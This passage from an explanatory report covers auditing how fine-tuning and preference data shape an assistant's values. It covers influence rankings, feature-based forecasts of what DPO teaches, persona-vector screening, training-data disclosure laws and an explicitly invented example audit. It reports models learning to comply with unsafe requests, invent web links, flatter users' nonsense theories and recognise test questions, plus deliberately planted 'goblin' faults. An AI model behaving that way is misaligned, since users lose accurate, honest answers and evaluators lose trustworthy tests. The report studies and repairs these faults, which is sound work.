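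| Where the trait comes from | Perfect ranking removes | Random deletion removes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 examples supply 90%, and the rest share the other 10% equally | 91% | 10% |
| Half the examples contribute equally, and the others nothing | 20% | 10% |
| All examples contribute equally | 10% | 10% |

The first row describes cases like planted facts and, to some extent, the refusals in OLMo's data. In the last row, a method could estimate every contribution exactly and still do no better than chance, because the order of its ranking would be meaningless.

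The effects of individual examples don't simply add up, which can make removal even less effective. If a few hundred examples are enough to teach a trait fully and the dataset contains thousands, a method can find and remove most of them and the model will still learn the trait. The bad career advice came close to this, since training on 5% of it did as much damage as training on all of it.

A trait that the model already has before fine-tuning is even harder to trace to individual examples. If fine-tuning only prompts the model to act as an assistant, and almost any assistant-like data can do that, then no fine-tuning example contributes separately to the liberal lean. After a quarter of the examples are deleted, the remaining three-quarters would have the same effect. The examples that created the lean would be in the pretraining or mid-training data, which the ranking didn't cover.

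Removal tests alone can't distinguish a trait that thousands of examples each teach weakly from one the model had before fine-tuning. Training on an unrelated part of the data, as Rosser and Lee did with coding problems, gives a better indication. This is a sensible first step for a developer because it takes one training run. If the trait still appears after that run, there is little reason to rank the other examples by influence.

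This is consistent with the evidence that fine-tuning data can change a model's stances. Bhatia and colleagues compared whole datasets, WildChat and Alpaca, and removing a tenth of either would leave its character much the same. A developer who wants to change a diffuse trait may do better to add examples that counter it, as the balanced economics answers did in Graham and colleagues' experiment.

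## What can an audit show about whose preferences a model carries?

Influence rankings often fail to find the examples behind a broad trait such as a liberal lean, so an auditor can't rely on them alone to learn whose preferences a model carries. It helps to ask separately what a dataset contains, what a model learned from it, and whose judgements its labels record. Each question needs different records:

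| What the auditor wants to know | Records and access needed |
|---|---|
| What the data contains | Every prompt, response and label, the filtering rules, and ideally the examples that the filters removed |
| What the model learned from it | Copies of the model from before and after training on the data and, to establish a cause, the means to retrain on altered data |
| Whose judgements the labels record | A code for the annotator behind each label, some background on each annotator, their instructions, and the names of any models that wrote or graded responses |

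An audit can reach very different answers depending on whether it examines the data, the trained model or the labelling task. In the "harmless" portion of HH-RLHF, the preferred responses are safer than the rejected ones, yet training on it made OLMo less safe. The workers who labelled it were identifying harm, not choosing answers they wanted.

### Forecasting what a dataset will teach

Movva and colleagues' features describe what annotators rewarded. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a description can predict what a model learns. They studied Dolci, the fine-tuning data published with OLMo 3. Its preference portion has about 260,000 pairs, according to *Predictive Data Debugging*, a page by the company Goodfire about the same research.

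The team fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's SFT data and trained a sparse autoencoder on its internal states. Single features were often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the researchers grouped features that tend to be active together. For each preference pair $i$ and feature group $R_m$, they calculated

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g\in R_m}\Big(\mathbf{1}[c_{i,g}>\tau]-\mathbf{1}[r_{i,g}>\tau]\Big)$$

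Here $c_{i,g}$ and $r_{i,g}$ measure how often feature $g$ is active in the preferred and rejected responses, $\tau$ is a small threshold, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The score is positive if the features appear more in the preferred response.

They also sorted the pairs into clusters $B_k$ by what the two responses discuss, ignoring which one the label favours. The forecast for a cluster is its average score, $\bar u_m(B_k)$, minus the average over all the other pairs:

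$$\text{forecast}_{k,m} = \bar u_m(B_k) - \bar u_m(\text{all other pairs})$$

Suppose a group has four features associated with refusing. In one pair, three of them appear only in the rejected response and the fourth in neither, so the score is −0.75. If the average score is −0.30 for pairs about crime fiction and −0.05 for all other pairs, the forecast is the difference, −0.25, and the labels discourage refusals in crime fiction more than elsewhere. The subtraction matters because preferred responses may be longer on every subject and so activate more features of all kinds.

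The researchers then trained the model with DPO, had the original and trained versions answer prompts from Dolci, and measured how much each feature group had changed. The forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes (an R² of 0.9). A second version of the method starts with a cluster of similar prompts, such as physics questions, and is used to identify what the labels reward in the answers. Its R² was only 0.58. Many of the clusters each cover about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

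An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the test was favourable because the prompts came from the training data and the same autoencoder produced the forecasts and measured the results. The figure therefore gives little information about subjects that the data never mentions, such as crime, on which a model's views changed when Graham and colleagues trained it on economics answers.

### Faults found and partly repaired

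Bhalla and colleagues' method flagged many pairs in which the preferred response complied with an unsafe request, often using a fictional setting as the excuse. In their tests on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, DPO made the models refuse fewer harmful requests. It also made them refuse fewer harmless ones, which was an improvement.

The prompt-based version found stranger things. After DPO, the model gave more web links in answers on sensitive topics, and the researchers checked the links by hand and found that almost all were invented. The model also praised users who sent it nonsensical theories of physics, although its scores on general tests of flattery hardly changed. Goodfire also describes a cluster that few developers would think to test for, made up of requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred responses contained the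 scene, and the rejected ones were polite refusals.

To repair such faults, the team tried deleting data, shifting the model's internal state during training, and adding a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, so that the model would attribute the behaviour to the request. They also tried reward shaping, which subtracts a score for the unwanted concept $u$ from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s_u(x,y)$$

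The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. A large enough $\lambda$ removes any reward for expressing the concept, and reversing the sign adds one. Reward shaping was the most reliable way to restore refusals of harmful requests, and it kept much of DPO's improvement in ability.

The narrower faults were harder to repair. Even the best method only partly reduced invented links, physics-related flattery, questionable fan fiction and a habit of recognising test questions, and only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Deleting the fan fiction pairs from the preference data did not stop DPO from strengthening the fan fiction behaviour. The researchers later found a much larger cluster of similar examples in the SFT data, which an audit of the preference data alone would have missed.

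The researchers also planted faults. In one experiment, they rewrote 5% of the SFT responses and added preference pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts so that the favoured answers mentioned goblins. The model then brought up goblins in about half its answers on unrelated tests, and the repairs greatly reduced this. But the researchers had built their goblin detector from separate examples of the trait, so the published experiment shows that they could suppress a known fault, not that they could have discovered it. Goodfire says on its page that the method also identified the planted data, but gives no detection rate.

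### Screening for a named trait

A developer who already has a trait in mind can use a simpler screen. The method in *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, starts with a plain-language description of a trait, such as "sycophantic". An automated process turns the description into an activation direction, as Lambert explains. The developer can then score every training example by projection difference, one of the fast methods that Kowal and colleagues timed, and review the highest-scoring examples.

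Lambert notes that this can flag examples that a language model misses when it filters data by reading the text. That is plausible because a response can push a model towards flattery without looking like flattery. Among the earlier experiments, the closest evidence from real data is Kowal and colleagues' test on volunteers' conversations. There, an even simpler score selected a small subset that taught the model to converse equally well with less harmful behaviour.

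Bhalla and colleagues used the same kind of direction to make a model more playful. They rewarded playfulness while training on Dolci, and a model judge rated the answers as more playful each time they increased the reward. Accuracy on other tests fell. This supports the idea that these directions correspond to something training can change, but it doesn't measure how many bad examples a screen would find.

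A persona vector can only detect a trait that someone has thought to name, whereas Bhalla and colleagues' method proposes candidate traits. Both need the dataset and access to the model's internal state, and both could miss traits that aren't visible in the text, such as a fondness for cats passed on through lists of numbers. Neither gives information about the people or models that chose the labels.

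### Open and closed models

With a fully open model such as OLMo, an outsider who has enough computing power can run all the experiments described above, including deleting some of the pairs and repeating the DPO stage.

The openness of a model like OLMo 2 doesn't settle whose preferences it carries, because GPT-4o, a closed model, graded the responses for OLMo 2's preference data. An auditor can read every label and the instructions GPT-4o received, but GPT-4o's judgements also depend on OpenAI's own training data, which is not public.

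The public datasets PRISM and Community Alignment include individual people's choices and information about their backgrounds, so researchers can compare groups of annotators. But an auditor of a commercial assistant can't assume that its developer used either dataset.

Some developers release a model's weights without the training data. If they release both the base model and the assistant, an auditor can measure how the model's values changed between the two, but can't tell which examples or training stage changed them. With a fully closed model, the auditor can only question the finished assistant and read what the company publishes.

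Those publications describe the people involved in broad terms. OpenAI lists AI trainers, red teamers (people who try to provoke bad behaviour), employees and users as sources of human feedback. Anthropic says in a notice about its training that human reviewers judge responses on criteria such as quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. This is useful, but an annotator judging "helpfulness" could still prefer either the answer that supports a car ban or the one that opposes it.

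### What disclosure laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, notes that a recent package of amendments postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems but did not change these enforcement powers.

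According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a provider's public summary of training content must cover every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. But the notice protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" as confidential business information and doesn't require companies to publish the exact mix of sources. The summary can therefore omit most of the information that matters for studying a model's values.

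OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text and names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Under "other sources", OpenAI writes that it and its vendors create data for many kinds of tasks, and that experienced professionals produced examples of office work. The form OpenAI filled in has no field for preference labels, annotators' instructions or annotators' backgrounds, and OpenAI did not volunteer any of this.

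The section on synthetic data is more informative. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as models that generated some of the training data, along with unnamed internal and third-party models, and lists safety and instruction-following among the purposes. A model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's stances, as the experiments with WildChat and Alpaca showed. An auditor could therefore look for stances that GPT-6 Astra shares with those earlier models. Shared stances wouldn't prove that the synthetic data was the source, since the models probably share much of their other training data.

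Many summaries are hard to find or vague. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026), the AI Accountability Lab, a Dublin research group, graded 38 of the 39 summaries it had found. Most got a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The group considered another 20 models to be missing a summary, and found only one summary from a Chinese company. These are the group's preliminary judgements, not rulings by the AI Office.

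California's AB 2013 comes slightly closer to covering preference data. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI systems publicly available in the state have had to post documentation on 12 topics. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), includes fine-tuning in its definition of training. For labelled datasets, developers have to describe "the types of labels used". They also have to disclose whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why.

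| | EU summary | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | Covered | Covered |
| Preference labels | No specific field | Types of labels only |
| Instructions to annotators | Not required | Not required |
| Who the annotators were | Not required | Not required |
| Models that wrote synthetic data | Names, for models on the market | Only whether the developer used synthetic data |

A developer could apparently satisfy AB 2013's rule on labels with a phrase such as "human preference ratings". The law also requires developers to disclose the sources or owners of their datasets, which might include a labelling company but not the people who work for it.

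Companies have disclosed less than the wording might suggest. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs. It mentions information from "human trainers and researchers" but doesn't describe any labels. Goodwin (2026), another law firm, found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had identified specific datasets in its California disclosure.

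xAI, the developer of Grok, is challenging the law, arguing that it compels speech and exposes trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend it. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), so the duty to publish remains in force. California argues that the summaries help people work out where a system's biases might come from. Even if the state wins, a list of data sources is unlikely to be enough to trace biases that come from preference labels.

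### Published values and public input

Some developers publish the values they want a model to have. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has a Model Spec for how its models should behave. In a description of its safeguards, Anthropic says that the constitution gives Claude core ethical principles to apply through its own reasoning, and that human trainers also review Claude's responses. In an older notice, Anthropic traces some of the principles to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

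These documents are the clearest public evidence of what the companies intend. They let a reader object to a particular principle, which is impossible when the only stated criterion is "quality". But they don't include the examples and labels meant to teach the principles, so a reader can't see how trainers applied the principles or what happened when two conflicted.

With the data, an auditor could check a principle directly. Take the principle that an assistant should present both sides of a political dispute. The relevant pairs are those in which exactly one response does so:

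$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the label favours the response that follows the principle}}{\text{pairs in which exactly one response follows it}}$$

If 400 pairs qualify and the labels favour the balanced response in 240, agreement is 60%, so the labels support the principle, though not strongly. A figure near 50% would suggest that the labels hardly teach the principle, and a lower figure would suggest that they work against it. The auditor would still have to check whether the labels favour the balanced responses only because they are longer or better written.

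Without the data, an outsider can only compare the principle with the model's answers. If they match, the principle may have shaped the model, or the model may already have behaved that way. If they don't match, the training data may not have reflected the principle, or training may have failed to teach it.

Public-input experiments instead address who decides on the principles. In 2023, for a project called *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI system. They then trained a model on a constitution based on the results and compared it with one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. The origin of the public principles is much easier to trace than that of principles written inside a company.

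Several steps still separated the votes from the model's answers. The organisers chose whom to invite, and combined and reworded the statements to make them usable for training. A language model then judged responses by the resulting principles, so how it applied a word such as "fair" mattered as much as what the public meant by it. An auditor could check that step by showing participants some of the response pairs and comparing their choices with the judging model's. The auditor would need the model's judgements for this, as well as the published principles.

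### An audit of one invented dataset

Suppose a company has trained an assistant with DPO on 20,000 preference pairs, and an auditor suspects that the assistant favours personal independence over family duty. The company gives the auditor everything they ask for. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The auditor first uses a model judge to find 600 prompts about caring for relatives, such as whether an ageing parent should move in, and to score the stance of both responses to each. In 450 of these pairs, both responses take the same stance, so only the other 150 can record a preference between independence and duty. The auditor cannot tell what annotators would have chosen in the 450 pairs if the responses had differed in stance, or what was in any prompts that the company discarded without keeping a record.

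The labels favour independence in 105 of the 150 pairs, or 70%. But the responses that favour independence also tend to be longer:

| The response favouring independence was | Pairs | Annotators preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 120 | 96 (80%) |
| Shorter | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| **Total** | **150** | **105 (70%)** |

If the answer favouring independence had been longer in half the pairs, annotators would have preferred it about 55% of the time, the average of 80% when it was longer and 30% when it was shorter. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so the annotators may have had no preference for independence. But the model trains on labels that aren't corrected for length. It could learn to write longer answers, to favour independence, or both, and an auditor couldn't tell which from the labels.

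The annotators may have favoured independence because they were instructed to prefer the more complete answer. To test this, the auditor recruits two similar groups to label the 150 pairs again, one with the original instructions and one without that sentence. The first group favours independence in 105 pairs (70%) and the second in 81 (54%), so the sentence seems to account for most of the apparent preference. Whoever wrote it may only have wanted to discourage lazy answers, but the model that wrote the responses happened to argue for independence at greater length. The auditor can't be sure that the new annotators would have agreed with the original ones, who may also have worked faster or for different pay.

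The company used 30 annotators, and their codes show that three of them labelled 75 of the 150 pairs. Those three favoured independence in 60 of their pairs (80%), and the other 27 did so in 45 of theirs (60%). The three may value independence more, they may have followed the rule about completeness more strictly, or the company may have given them different pairs. Having other people label the same 75 pairs would test the last possibility. The company recorded each annotator's age and country but not their religion or whether they had ever cared for a relative, so the auditor can't check the differences that seem most likely to matter.

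Finally, the auditor trains several copies of the model on each version of the data and asks them new questions about family care:

| Model | Answers favouring independence |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 40% |
| After DPO on all 20,000 pairs | 55% |
| After DPO without the 600 pairs about care | 52% |
| After DPO without 600 random pairs | 54% |

DPO raised the figure by 15 points, so the auditor's suspicion about the model was right. But removing every preference pair about caring for relatives lowered the figure by only two points more than removing random pairs did. The 150 labels therefore explain very little of what the model learned.

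The rest of the increase may come from advice on other subjects, such as careers or travel, in which the preferred responses stress personal choice. Or the model may already have had the tendency, and almost any training as an assistant would have brought it out. Training a copy only on the coding pairs, much as Rosser and Lee did with coding problems, would help distinguish these explanations. If the tendency still appeared, the auditor would have to look at the earlier stages of training, which may not have involved annotators.

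The company could truthfully report that its annotators showed no clear preference for independence, even though its assistant favoured independence in 55% of answers. An outsider who could only question the finished assistant would find the 55% figure but couldn't tell that it was 40% before DPO.
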